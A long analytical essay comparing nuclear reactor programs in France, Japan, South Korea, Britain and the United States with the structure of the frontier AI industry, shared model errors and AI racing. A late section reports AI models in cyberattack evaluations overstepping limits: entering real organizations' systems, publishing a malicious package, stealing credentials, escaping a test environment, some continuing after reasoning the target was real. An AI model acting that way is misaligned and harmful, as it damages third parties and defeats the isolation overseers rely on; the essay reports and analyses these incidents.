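The project had no full-time director until 2015, and EDF's engineering division acted as both the client and the manager of the work. EDF had also cut the number of contracts to about 150, from more than 500 for an N4 plant, and given its largest contractors more of the engineering. Some of these contractors lacked the skills to do that engineering or to supervise their subcontractors.

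Those skills had faded during the long pause after the N4s. At Flamanville, workers left out reinforcing pins in the concrete base. Bad welds on the steel lining of the containment caused a delay of about 11 months, and faulty welds on the supports of the main crane caused a delay of more than a year. In 2017 EDF announced that welds on the main steam pipes were not good enough, and the regulator refused to let EDF postpone the most difficult repairs until after startup.

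EDF tried to divide the overrun by cause, using the 2015 estimate of 10.5 billion euros. The last column of the table combines EDF's two sets of percentages, weighted by the size of each overrun.

| Cause | Contracts | Engineering | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| More materials and work than planned | 35% | 27% | 33% |
| Faults, accidents and the difficulties of a first unit | 38% | 9% | 31% |
| Delay | 15% | 44% | 22% |
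| New regulatory requirements | 12% | 20% | 14% |

Regulation accounts directly for only about a seventh of the overrun. Folz calls this division by cause imprecise and sometimes arbitrary, and disputes over new rules for pressure equipment caused some of the delay. But most of the extra cost came from a poor estimate, an unfinished design and bad workmanship. This weakens Devanney's case that an independent regulator ruined French nuclear construction.

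Three other EPRs help separate the effects of the design from those of the builders. Areva and Siemens sold one to a Finnish utility in 2003, promising to build it at Olkiluoto in 48 months for 3 billion euros. Work began in 2005, and the reactor reached the grid in March 2022. EDF was not the architect-engineer there, so its project management cannot explain why the Finnish reactor was almost as slow as the French one.

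EDF was a minority partner in the two reactors at Taishan, China. They took 110 and 113 months from first concrete to commercial operation, about twice the planned 52. Folz put their combined cost at about 12.35 billion euros, so each cost about half what EDF then expected to spend at Flamanville. Lower Chinese wages account for some of the difference. But China was starting many reactors in those years, so Taishan could draw on experienced companies and crews that France no longer had.

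According to the Cour des comptes, Taishan's first reactor performed badly for three years, possibly because of a general design fault in the bottom of the vessel.

Lessons from one of these projects did not always reach the next, even with the same vendor. Olkiluoto started more than two years before Flamanville, and EDF and Areva had set up a joint engineering company partly to pass on lessons from it. Folz found that few of those lessons reached Flamanville. Areva was competing with EDF for export orders, and it moved many of its engineers to Finland when Olkiluoto got into trouble. The Cour des comptes also reports that confidentiality clauses still restrict what EPR owners can tell one another.

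### Japan and South Korea

Japan and South Korea built reactors faster than France, though their industries were organized quite differently. The construction times in the table are averages from Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's six-country sample.

| Country | Nuclear utilities | Reactor vendors | Average construction time (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 10, mostly private | Mitsubishi, Toshiba and Hitachi, after early units from Westinghouse and General Electric | 4.1 |
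| South Korea | 1, state-controlled | Westinghouse, Framatome, Combustion Engineering and Canada's AECL, then a domestic manufacturer | 4.9 |
| France | 1, state-owned | Framatome | 6.45 |
| United States | About 50, mostly private | Westinghouse, General Electric, Combustion Engineering and Babcock & Wilcox | 9.27 |

Japan had nearly as many vendors as the United States and far more utilities than France, but its utilities usually kept to the same vendors. Kansai Electric, for example, bought pressurized-water reactors, mostly from Mitsubishi, while Tokyo Electric Power bought boiling-water reactors from General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi. The vendor was usually responsible for most of the plant, including its construction, so utilities did not need a separate architect-engineer for each project.

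Japanese companies also had regular work for decades. Japan connected almost two reactors a year from 1970 to 1997, or fewer than one a year for each of its three domestic vendors. Framatome was receiving five or six orders a year in the late 1970s, so the Japanese companies did not need French order volumes to build quickly.

Japan also built quickly without copying an old design. Tokyo Electric Power started building Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, the world's first advanced boiling-water reactor, in November 1992 and connected it to the grid in January 1996. That took about 39 months, less time than any French reactor took. The vendors had spent more than a decade developing the design before construction began, whereas EDF had hardly started the detailed engineering of the EPR when it began building it.

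Japan's average construction time of 4.1 years makes the country look somewhat faster than it was, because it counts only from the first concrete. Before that, utilities had to win over local governments, fishing cooperatives and landowners, which could take ten years or more. This gave engineers time to finish the design.

South Korea is closer to the French case because one state-controlled utility, KEPCO, bought every reactor. But KEPCO began with several vendors. It bought its first reactor from Westinghouse, a heavy-water reactor from AECL, and two reactors from Framatome based on the French 900-megawatt plants. In the late 1980s it chose a Combustion Engineering design as the basis of a Korean standard and required the American company to transfer the technology. KEPCO and its successor built twelve reactors of this type, including the first pair.

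KEPCO thus roughly followed David and Rothwell's advice to try several designs before repeating one, and Lovering and her colleagues found that Korean costs fell over time. The cost figures came from the Korean industry itself, which weakens that evidence. South Korea also had a scandal like the one at Creusot Forge. In 2013 its regulator discovered forged test certificates for safety cables, and several reactors had to stop while the utility replaced the cables.

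A single large buyer did not give Britain a standard reactor design. The state utility for England and Wales, the Central Electricity Generating Board, chose the advanced gas-cooled reactor in 1965. But it and its Scottish counterpart ordered the first five stations from three industrial groups, each with its own design. Construction of the first station, Dungeness B, began in 1965, and it did not supply the grid until 1983. Britain's high Herfindahl index therefore overstates its uniformity, because stations of the same general type differed in ways that mattered to the builders.

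### Vogtle and Summer: one design, two owners

In the 2000s American utilities had a chance to standardize, which they had failed to do in the 1970s. Westinghouse had a new pressurized-water reactor, the AP1000, which uses gravity and natural circulation for emergency cooling and so needs fewer pumps and valves. The NRC certified the design before construction and could issue a single license to build and operate each plant. Two groups of utilities ordered identical pairs of AP1000s, one for Vogtle in Georgia and one for Summer in South Carolina. Both projects used the same vendor and main construction contractor.

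All four reactors were under construction by the end of 2013, and both projects fell behind schedule. Westinghouse had not finished enough of the detailed design. Factories that had never made large nuclear modules delivered them late or with faults, and the regulator had to approve changes to the certified design. Responsibility shifted between companies as the contractor changed owners, and Westinghouse eventually bought the construction business. Losses on the two projects drove Westinghouse into bankruptcy in March 2017.

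The owners of Summer abandoned the project four months later, after spending about 9 billion dollars. At Vogtle, Georgia Power and its partners brought in the engineering company Bechtel and continued building. Unit 3 reached the grid in the spring of 2023, about 121 months after its first concrete, and unit 4 followed in March 2024. The two reactors were originally estimated at about 14 billion dollars but cost more than 30 billion, and they came online about seven years late.

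The American projects at Vogtle and Summer therefore failed despite using one design, but they were a poor test of repetition. The four reactors started within about eight months of one another, so lessons from starting one came too late to help the next. EDF had made a similar error when it began building all four N4s before running one. American companies had also started almost no reactors for thirty years, so most of the workers and suppliers were new to building reactors as well as to the design.

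The different outcomes at the two sites had more to do with money than engineering. The federal government guaranteed about 12 billion dollars of loans for Vogtle but none for Summer. Vogtle was still slow and expensive to build, but the guarantees helped its owners finish it.

### Weighing the other explanations

EDF was its own architect-engineer, so it kept any savings from what it learned. An American engineering firm that was paid its costs plus a fee might learn to work faster by its third plant, but it had little reason to charge the customer less. Mark McCabe's *Principals, Agents, and the Learning Curve* (1996) examined this conflict of interest. In the regression on 128 French and American projects, costs fell only when the same architect-engineer repeated the same model, which fits this explanation.

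However, the American companies that did their own engineering had mixed results. Duke Power built nearly as cheaply as the French, but the Tennessee Valley Authority took more than 23 years to build Watts Bar 1. Commonwealth Edison, another low-cost builder, always hired the same outside firm, Sargent & Lundy, to design its nuclear plants. A long relationship with one engineering firm may work as well as employing engineers directly.

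One of the quickest American projects of the period also depended on repetition. Florida Power and Light built its second reactor at St. Lucie with the same vendor and architect-engineer as the first. It started construction in June 1977 and connected the reactor to the grid 72 months later, in June 1983. That was slightly faster than the French average, although the Three Mile Island accident happened during construction.

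Flamanville is the clearest evidence that in-house engineering is not enough. EDF was the architect-engineer there too, but it had a new design and few people who had built a reactor. After the Cour des comptes criticized the mixing of roles, EDF separated the part of the company that orders a plant from the part that builds it in an April 2024 reorganization.

France began its large program with light-water reactors, which American companies had been developing for two decades. *Nuclear Power Reactors: A Study in Technological Lock-in* (1990), by the economist Robin Cowan, explains how this type came to dominate. The US Navy chose light water for its submarines in the early 1950s because it needed a compact reactor soon. Westinghouse used that experience to build the first large American civilian plant, and government subsidies then helped American vendors sell light-water reactors in Europe.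 Each sale added to light water's lead in experience, which gave buyers a reason to choose it even if another type might eventually have been better.

France was one of these buyers. When Pompidou's government dropped the gas-graphite reactor in 1969, EDF gained access to experience that other companies and American taxpayers had largely paid for. The French industry had done less well on its own, with just as few producers. EDF had built six gas-graphite reactors and changed their size or design almost every time.

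The same industry also struggled with a later French design. EDF and its foreign partners started building Superphénix, a large reactor cooled by liquid sodium, in 1976, while EDF was building standard reactors at nearby Bugey. Superphénix took nine years to reach the grid, ran only intermittently and closed in the late 1990s. EDF had as much money, political support and engineering talent for it as for the standard reactors, so the unfamiliar technology is the most likely reason for the difference.

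Both the N4 and the EPR were new designs that France built when orders were scarce, so the French record alone cannot separate the effect of a new design from the effect of scarce orders. Projects elsewhere help a little. The table lists the time from first concrete to grid connection.

| Project | Was the design new? | Were the builders starting reactors regularly? | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| CP1 series, France (average) | No, adapted from American plants | Yes | 65 |
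| Sizewell B, Britain | No, adapted from the SNUPPS plants | No | 79 |
| Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, Japan | Yes | Yes | 39 |
| Taishan 1, China | Yes | Yes | 104 |
| Vogtle 3, United States | Yes | No | 121 |
| N4 series, France (average) | Yes | No | 126 |
| Flamanville 3, France | Yes | No | 204 |

In the slowest projects, inexperienced or underused builders worked on a new design. Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6 suggests that regular builders can handle a new design quickly if the vendors finish it first. Sizewell B, Britain's only pressurized-water reactor, suggests that a proven design limits the damage when builders lack recent practice. But these are only seven entries from five countries with different wages, rules and working hours, and other examples could weaken the pattern.

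Steady orders matter because much of the knowledge is held by people and suppliers rather than recorded in drawings. A welder who has qualified for nuclear work will take another job if the next reactor is ten years away, and a factory will let its certification lapse.

State backing let EDF keep building when private American utilities were slowing or cancelling their reactors, but it alone does not explain how fast reactors were built. Japan's mostly private utilities built fastest, while the federally owned Tennessee Valley Authority abandoned several reactors. However, Japanese utilities had regional monopolies and prices that let them recover their costs, so like EDF they faced little risk of being unable to pay for a plant.

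Demand is harder to separate from the other causes because it determines how regularly reactors are ordered. Electricity use in Japan grew fast enough to justify new reactors into the 1990s. In France it did not, so EDF's willingness to build surplus capacity gave its builders only a few more years of practice.

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel's estimates allow a rough calculation of how much uniformity contributed. In their baseline, moving from the American to the French level of uniformity, as measured by the Herfindahl index, shortens construction by 17 percent, or about 1.6 years for an average American reactor. That would explain a little over half of the 2.8-year gap between the countries. The smaller effects from their six-country sample would explain between 30 and 45 percent. The number of producers could account for some of the rest.

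These figures measure how alike the reactors were, and fewer producers would not always have made them more alike. EDF could have ordered a different plant for every site, as it did with its gas-graphite reactors. American utilities could in principle have ordered identical plants together, and the SNUPPS group tried, but it finished only two of the five plants it planned. A single buyer could commit to a whole series and keep that commitment when demand fell, while dozens of buyers needed an agreement that any of them could leave.

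Japan achieved similar results through stable partnerships and government planning. Its example suggests that a country with several utilities and vendors can still build quickly, provided that each vendor gets regular work and can finish a design before starting construction. These conditions were easier to arrange with ten utilities than with fifty. Concentration, mainly among buyers, therefore probably made success more likely in France, but it was neither necessary nor sufficient.

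### The new American and French programs

The United States and France are planning to build reactors in series again. In 2026 the Trump administration committed $17.5 billion in loans to help start ten AP1000 reactors, partly to supply data centers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Trump administration announces $17.5 billion in loans*, seven utilities and energy companies have signed letters of intent, and the Energy Department will choose five sites for two reactors each. The department wants all ten under construction by 2030 and producing power in the mid-2030s.

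The loans will pay for parts that take a long time to make, not for construction. Each two-reactor project could receive up to $3.5 billion in loans, and Westinghouse and the utilities would add up to $5 billion across the five projects. That is at most about $4.5 billion per project, whereas Vogtle cost more than $30 billion. The owners would still have to find most of the money and could still withdraw.

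The plan corrects some of the mistakes of the previous attempt. Westinghouse now has a finished design, with reactors running in Georgia and China, and factories could receive a bulk order for components. In October 2026 the NRC renewed the design's certification, according to POWER Magazine's *NRC Updates AP1000 Reactor Design Certification* (2026). But starting ten reactors at almost the same time would leave little chance to learn from one site before work begins at the next. Unless more reactors follow, any savings would have to come mainly from Vogtle's experience and from larger orders.

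France's plan involves fewer companies but a less proven design. EDF controls Framatome and the company that makes the turbines, so the industry is more concentrated than it was in the 1970s. EDF intends to build six reactors of a new type, the EPR2, in pairs at Penly, Gravelines and Bugey. The EPR2 is a simplified EPR, with three main safety systems instead of four and a single containment wall instead of a double one. These changes should make the reactor easier to build, but the first pair will again be the first of its kind.

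The estimated cost of the EPR2 programme has risen from 51.7 billion euros in 2021 to 72.8 billion in late 2025, both in 2020 prices. The Cour des comptes puts it at 84 billion in 2025 prices, according to World Nuclear News' *Low electricity prices could impact EPR2 programme funding, auditor warns* (2026), but most of the difference between 72.8 and 84 billion is inflation. For about 10 gigawatts, 72.8 billion comes to roughly 7,300 euros per kilowatt. That is only about 15 percent less than Flamanville 3 after adjusting for inflation, although the two estimates may not cover the same items. EDF therefore does not expect repetition to bring costs back to 1980s levels.

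The French state plans to lend EDF 60 percent of the money at a subsidized rate and guarantee a price of up to 100 euros per megawatt-hour in 2024 prices. Such aid needs the European Commission's approval, and the Commission opened an in-depth investigation on 31 March 2026. It was worried that the aid could strengthen EDF, which already produces more than 75 percent of French electricity, according to *72,8 milliards d’euros : Bruxelles pose ses conditions au nucléaire français* (2026). In October, La Lettre's *Les négos sous tension d'EDF avec Bruxelles sur le financement des EPR2* (2026) reported that the Commission wanted more power lines to neighboring countries and a guarantee that other companies could buy part of the output.

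EDF was due to make its final investment decision by the end of 2026, but it needs the Commission's approval first. Révolution Énergétique's *Nouveaux réacteurs nucléaires EPR* reported a few weeks before that deadline that Paris and Brussels had still not agreed. By 4 December, the Commission had not ruled and EDF had not decided.

In January 2025, the Cour des comptes advised EDF to wait until it had secured the financing and made enough progress on the detailed design, because it was concerned that France might repeat Flamanville's early start. The detailed design phase had begun only in July 2024, after reviewers judged the project unready in 2023. *EDF : le programme nucléaire des EPR2 sur la bonne voie* (Deye, 2026) reports that a new review in October 2026 by Hervé Guillou, a former head of the shipbuilder Naval Group, found the program on track.

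Preparation has continued. Work on the Penly site began in 2024, and the government authorized site preparation at Gravelines in August 2026 (World Nuclear News, *Second EPR site authorised for site preparations*, 2026). EDF has also hired the engineering company Technip Energies to help manage construction (World Nuclear News, *EDF teams up with Technip Energies for EPR2 delivery*, 2026), so it no longer relies only on its own engineers. EDF expects to pour the first concrete at Penly at the end of 2028 and to start the first reactor in 2038 at the earliest.

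The industry also has to rebuild its workforce and factories. The Cour des comptes reports an estimate that it will need 100,000 workers by 2033 in addition to the existing 200,000. Framatome wants to build a new forge at Le Creusot that could supply parts for two reactors a year, because only Japan, China and South Korea can now make the largest pieces. The forge's expected cost has risen from 579 million euros to more than a billion, according to L'Internaute's *Framatome : le plan à un milliard d'euros pour rapatrier le secret nucléaire*.

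Framatome will go ahead with the forge only if the government approves eight more EPR2s, because six reactors would not give it enough work. On 1 December 2026 President Emmanuel Macron said he would announce those eight "in a few days", according to Journal du Net's *Emmanuel Macron annoncera huit nouveaux réacteurs nucléaires*. The government's Nuclear Policy Council was due to meet on 8 December, and the sites for the additional reactors were still undecided.

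## Which parts of the comparison carry over to frontier AI?

The nuclear findings about shared faults apply to frontier AI more closely than the findings about cost and speed. AI developers copy a finished model almost for free and replace it within months, so they gain little from the repetition that helped EDF. But a fault in a model reaches everyone who uses it, and models from competing companies often make the same mistakes. In 2026, one testing contractor's error also allowed models from four developers to break into real companies' systems.

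### The sector in late 2026

Frontier AI developers are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models. The table shows how much computing power five of the largest used at the end of 2025, as estimated by the research institute Epoch AI in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The estimates are in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

| Developer | Thousand H100 equivalents | 90% range |
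|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743 | 1,251–2,185 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583 | 1,008–2,549 |
| Anthropic | 1,190 | 842–1,717 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996 | 606–1,638 |
| SpaceXAI | 615 | 551–700 |

A Herfindahl index based on these five companies' shares is about 0.22, close to the 0.20 that five equal companies would give. The index for American reactor vendors in 1980 was 0.29. By this measure, frontier AI looks more like the American reactor market than the French one. Including other developers would make it look even less concentrated, since Epoch AI estimates that the five together probably used under half of the world's AI computing power.

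Some companies, including several in China, publish the files that make up their models so that anyone can run a copy. These open-weight models trail the best closed ones by an uncertain number of months. At the end of July 2026, Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, predicted a Chinese equivalent of Anthropic's powerful Mythos model by the end of the year or early 2027 (quoted in Gallagher, Manson and Robertson, *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security*). His forecast implies a lag of at least five to eight months. *Moats and Monetization in AI* (2026), an investment analysis by Morningstar, attributes the strength of Chinese open-weight models partly to distillation, which here means training a model on the outputs of an American one.

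The developers' suppliers are more concentrated than the developers. Nvidia's chips provide most of the world's AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them, had 72.5 percent of the world's contract chipmaking in the second quarter of 2026, as reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung was second with 5.9 percent, according to The Tribune's *TSMCs global foundry market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). These shares, which include chips for phones and other products, give a Herfindahl index of about 0.53.

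Epoch AI found that five cloud and internet companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. Epoch AI lists Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave as OpenAI's main suppliers, and Google and Amazon as Anthropic's, so Google rents computers to a company it competes with.

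Few firms can test frontier models for dangerous abilities. Irregular, an Israeli start-up with about 45 employees, has tested models for four of the five developers in the table. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four outside evaluators access to its internal systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of the four, METR, had also been in talks with Anthropic about reviewing its models' behavior.

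The current structure of the AI market may not last. *Who Wins AI?* (Gahntz, 2026) describes four possible markets, which differ in how much capital a developer needs and whether customers see models as interchangeable. In one, falling costs let many more companies catch up with the leaders. In another, each generation costs more than the last and only the largest technology companies can compete. Reactor vendors faced slower change, but the American market still went from a boom to no orders within a decade.

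### Copies in place of a series

A frontier developer is more like EDF than Framatome. It designs the model, runs it for customers on its own or rented computers, and can change it for all of them at once, as EDF could order one repair for a whole series of reactors. An open-weight model is more like an American reactor. Its developer can publish a corrected version, but each user decides whether to install it, much as American utilities decided whether to act on INPO's recommendations.

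EDF needed years of discipline to keep its plants alike, but an AI developer gets uniformity automatically because every copy of a model is the same file. OpenAI's products serve around a billion people, by Epoch AI's count, and everyone who uses a given model uses the same design. Deployments differ in what surrounds the model, such as its instructions, the tools it can use and the systems it can reach. Much of the variety among American plants also arose outside the reactor.

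The savings from building the same reactor repeatedly have no close counterpart in AI, because a developer builds a model once and then needs only chips and electricity to serve more users. AI has become cheaper mainly because developers and chipmakers kept changing their products. Morningstar's analysts say the price of a fixed level of ability has collapsed since 2023.

Developers release new frontier models every few months, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?*, whereas EDF built its CP1 series over eleven years. AI developers are therefore nearly always where EDF was at the start of a new series, when the first reactors cost more and revealed unexpected faults. Their budgets reflect this. In 2025, OpenAI used roughly half of its computing power for research and training and the rest for serving customers. Engineering and preparation for operation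 made up about 11 percent of the cost at Tricastin, the cheapest repeated French pair, and about 26 percent at Chooz, the first N4 pair. Computing power and construction spending are different measures, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that AI developers spend far more of their effort on design.

AI developers change designs often, but unlike the builders of Flamanville, they work without long breaks. They are more like the experienced builders who quickly finished Japan's Kashiwazaki-Kariwa 6, which was also a new design. But that reactor's vendors had more than a decade to prepare, and AI developers have much less time to study a model before releasing it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* puts the typical turnaround for a set of security tests at 48 to 72 hours.

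### A product that gains new abilities

A reactor does the same job throughout its life, so its operators can spend decades learning how it fails. French reactors grew by about two thirds from the first series to the last, while OpenAI's computing power grew about seventeenfold in two years. More computing power does not directly produce new abilities, but each generation of models can do things the last could not. Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company, told The Indian Express that even AI developers admit they do not fully know what their latest models can do.

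Tests become outdated quickly for the same reason. Anthropic's first cybersecurity evaluations, in February 2025, used 40 challenges. By the time it released Mythos 5 in 2026, it was also testing whether models could find previously unknown weaknesses in software, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). A good score for one generation of models provides little evidence about an ability that appears in the next, whereas a pump that worked well in the CP1 reactors would probably work well in the CP2s.

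Developers should still be able to use what they learn about isolating a test environment, monitoring a model's actions and stopping a run when the model changes. This experience concerns the equipment around the model, which changes more slowly. It will be less useful if a later model can get past a barrier that contained earlier ones, and Irregular warns in its own account that better use of existing safeguards may stop being enough.

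France's experience with oversight also carries over in part. EDF knew its plants better than its regulator did, and outside evaluators likewise depend on what AI developers show them. OpenAI's November agreements offer access to training data, source code and unreleased versions of models. This access reveals much more than a finished product does, but OpenAI chose the evaluators and defined their first tasks.

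### Faults that stop plants and faults that spread

The faults that France's reactors shared mostly reduced electricity output, and a crack at Civaux did not damage the pipes at Chooz. A fault in an AI model can do harm more directly, because people look for such faults on purpose. Someone who finds a way around a model's safeguards can use it against every copy the same day and tell others how.

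Repairs can also be faster for AI models than for reactors. EDF needed months to replace pipes at each reactor, while a developer can change a model on its own servers for all customers at once. Open-weight models lack this advantage because the developer cannot change the copies that other people run.

A large, uniform fleet should reveal rare faults early, and a widely used AI model should reveal them much sooner. If a billion people each made one request a day, a fault that occurs once in 100 million requests would appear about ten times a day. By comparison, a fault that occurs once in 100 reactor-years would take nearly two years to appear in the French fleet. A fault can still go unnoticed after it appears, though. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of its cybersecurity tests and found six, or about one in 23,500, in which a model had entered real organizations' systems. All six involved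 Irregular's test environment. The earliest dated from April 2026, but Anthropic did not start its review until late July.

Withdrawing a faulty model would probably be easier than closing a series of reactors. France had to buy power from its neighbors to replace the output of 32 closed reactors in 2022. According to Morningstar, customers on platforms that offer many models can switch between them with almost no effort. The chips that ran the withdrawn model could also run another. Switching would not help, however, if the replacement had the same fault. A fault in the chips would be harder to work around because so much of the industry uses Nvidia's.

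### Do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) models a simple version of this problem, in which employers rank job applicants with either a shared algorithm or their own judgment. Each employer may do better with the algorithm, yet the group can make worse hires overall if everyone adopts it. When the algorithm underrates a good applicant, every employer using it makes the same error, whereas employers judging separately may not all do so.

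Researchers disagree about whether society as a whole loses much from monoculture. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) calculates a limit on the losses in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture does not seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. Other theorists argue that applicants can gain on average, because those who receive several offers can choose among them. All of these results concern hiring, where a bad decision usually harms one applicant or employer, so they provide little evidence about a fault that an attacker can exploit.

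Buying models from several companies would protect customers if the models failed independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested this using hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will agree on many right answers, so the study measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

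| Data set | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company agreed more often, but on HELM this added only about 2 percentage points. Accuracy mattered much more. The study's regression predicts 60 percent agreement for two HELM models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74 percent if both are one standard deviation more accurate than average. If that pattern continues, the best models will share more errors as they improve. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Goel and colleagues that also found that more capable models make more similar mistakes.

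Part of the agreement may come from the questions. Accurate models get the easy ones right, so the questions they both miss tend to be difficult or badly written, and a wrong answer in the key would make two correct models look as if they shared an error. Developers also train on much of the same public text, and some build on one another's models without saying so. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer chose the same answer on 99.87 percent of the questions both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no announced connection between the models. A customer who bought both for safety would have gained almost no protection, just as a utility would gain little by buying reactors from two vendors that used the same nickel alloy.

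Smaller studies also found that models share errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 models tested got wrong. On one of them, all 37 chose the same wrong answer from nine wrong options. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with Anthropic's Claude models and found that they made some of the same errors confidently. It used only 46 questions, and not all of its results were statistically significant.

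Shared errors also make one model less reliable as a check on another. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. In their simulated job market, 20 employers each chose a model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants it ranked highest. About 20 percent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3 percent if the employers had ranked people at random. Some of those applicants may have been poorly suited to the job, so the figure may overstate the effect of errors.

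This evidence consists of wrong answers to exam questions and ratings of résumés, from models older than those on sale in late 2026. It shows that choosing among five developers offers less protection than five independent designs would, just as shared materials weakened the protection that variety gave American reactors. It does not establish that two models share a security weakness.

### One contractor and four developers

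Irregular tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, so developers can add safeguards before release. In a typical test, the model has to break into a simulated company's computers and retrieve hidden information. Developers turn off some of the usual safeguards to measure what the model can do without them. In the 2026 tests, the models' instructions described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but Irregular had left it connected.

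| Developer | Disclosed in 2026 | What its models did |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Entered the systems of three organizations |
| OpenAI | 4 August | Exploited a weakness in a real website, then found and used its credentials |
| Meta | Early August | Hacked a third party's service |
| Google | 18 September | Entered the systems of three companies, once by guessing a password and twice with login details found in public records |

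One cause was that Irregular's engineers invented a company for a test and missed that a real website used the same name. In a handful of runs, models attacked that site instead of the simulated target. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 did so in four runs and obtained credentials and several hundred rows of data.

In one of Anthropic's other two cases, Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on a public registry, where it stayed for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One of those systems belonged to a security company, and the model stole and used the company's credentials. In the other case, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

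The same error in the test setup exposed models from several developers, but they behaved differently and did not all do equal damage. Opus 4.7 continued in all four runs after its written reasoning had identified the target as real. Mythos 5 at first reasoned that publishing the package would be wrong on the real internet, then concluded that it was in a simulation. The research model stopped once it had evidence that its target was real. According to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), Google reported that its Gemini model also stopped itself each time, and the company saw no need to announce the incidents.

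Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, blamed human error and time pressure, according to Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’*. He said that staff had not set up the isolation controls as intended and that the models had not broken through them. OpenAI (2026) also attributed its case to a misconfigured test environment. Anthropic described a misunderstanding between itself and Irregular, and accepted that both companies should have checked the internet connections beforehand and watched the tests more closely. Anthropic also judged that Mythos 5 should not have tried to publish the package, whatever the model had concluded about its surroundings.

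Irregular attributes the disclosures to one issue in a single test scenario, and Constantin (2026) largely accepts that explanation in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. But according to Anthropic's account, its three incidents came from three different scenarios. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, told The Record that a shared root cause is not the same as a single incident. The open internet connection seems to explain all the cases, while the duplicated name explains only some.

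The warning reached the other developers through the contractor, Irregular. Anthropic started its review on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed a separate breach, and told Irregular about its findings on 27 July. Irregular notified OpenAI two days later and says it told all the affected developers in late July. The public learned of the cases one company at a time over seven weeks. In early August, Irregular declined to say whether other clients were affected (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*).

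Two other breaches that summer had different causes. OpenAI's models escaped from the company's test environment through an unknown software weakness and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In late July, models from OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorized actions during tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute, which had deliberately connected them to the internet.

The Irregular cases most closely resemble the faulty steel from Creusot Forge, a supplier's problem that affected reactors of different designs. In both, customers relied on a supplier's assurance without checking it themselves. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* proposes that evaluators record each test's configuration so that they can tell every affected client when they later find a mistake. Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests, according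 to Semafor. Lahav and the UK institute still argue that controlled access may be the best way to measure what some models can do.

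## Would fewer frontier AI developers learn about safety faster?

Fewer developers would probably put less pressure on one another to hurry. A single developer could also apply a lesson to all its models at once, as EDF could with a series of reactors. But EDF was sometimes slow to act on what it knew, and a lone AI developer would have no rivals to catch its mistakes. American utilities shared safety lessons through a joint institute, INPO, without merging. AI developers have promised similar arrangements and had put a few into practice by the end of November 2026.

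### Do more rivals make AI more dangerous?

Advocates of fewer developers worry most about racing, in which each company neglects safety for fear that another will finish first. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of such a race. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins, so a team can get ahead by being less careful. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

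A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, even its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning is worth s × e more to it than losing. But the cut also adds ε to the risk of disaster in the races the team would have won anyway, which is one race in n if there are n teams. The gain and the loss balance at

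s = μ ÷ (e × n)

or at full safety if this comes to more than 1. Below that ceiling, doubling the number of teams halves their safety.

The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from the model's formulas with e = 1. A team can win by taking risks when μ is small, but skill mostly decides the race when μ is large.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, μ = 1 | 5 teams, μ = 1 | 2 teams, μ = 10 | 5 teams, μ = 10 |
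|---|---|---|---|---|
| No one's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 1.3% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger. The exception is a race decided by skill in which each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams take risks in such a race, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that encouraging teams to merge would help in most situations.

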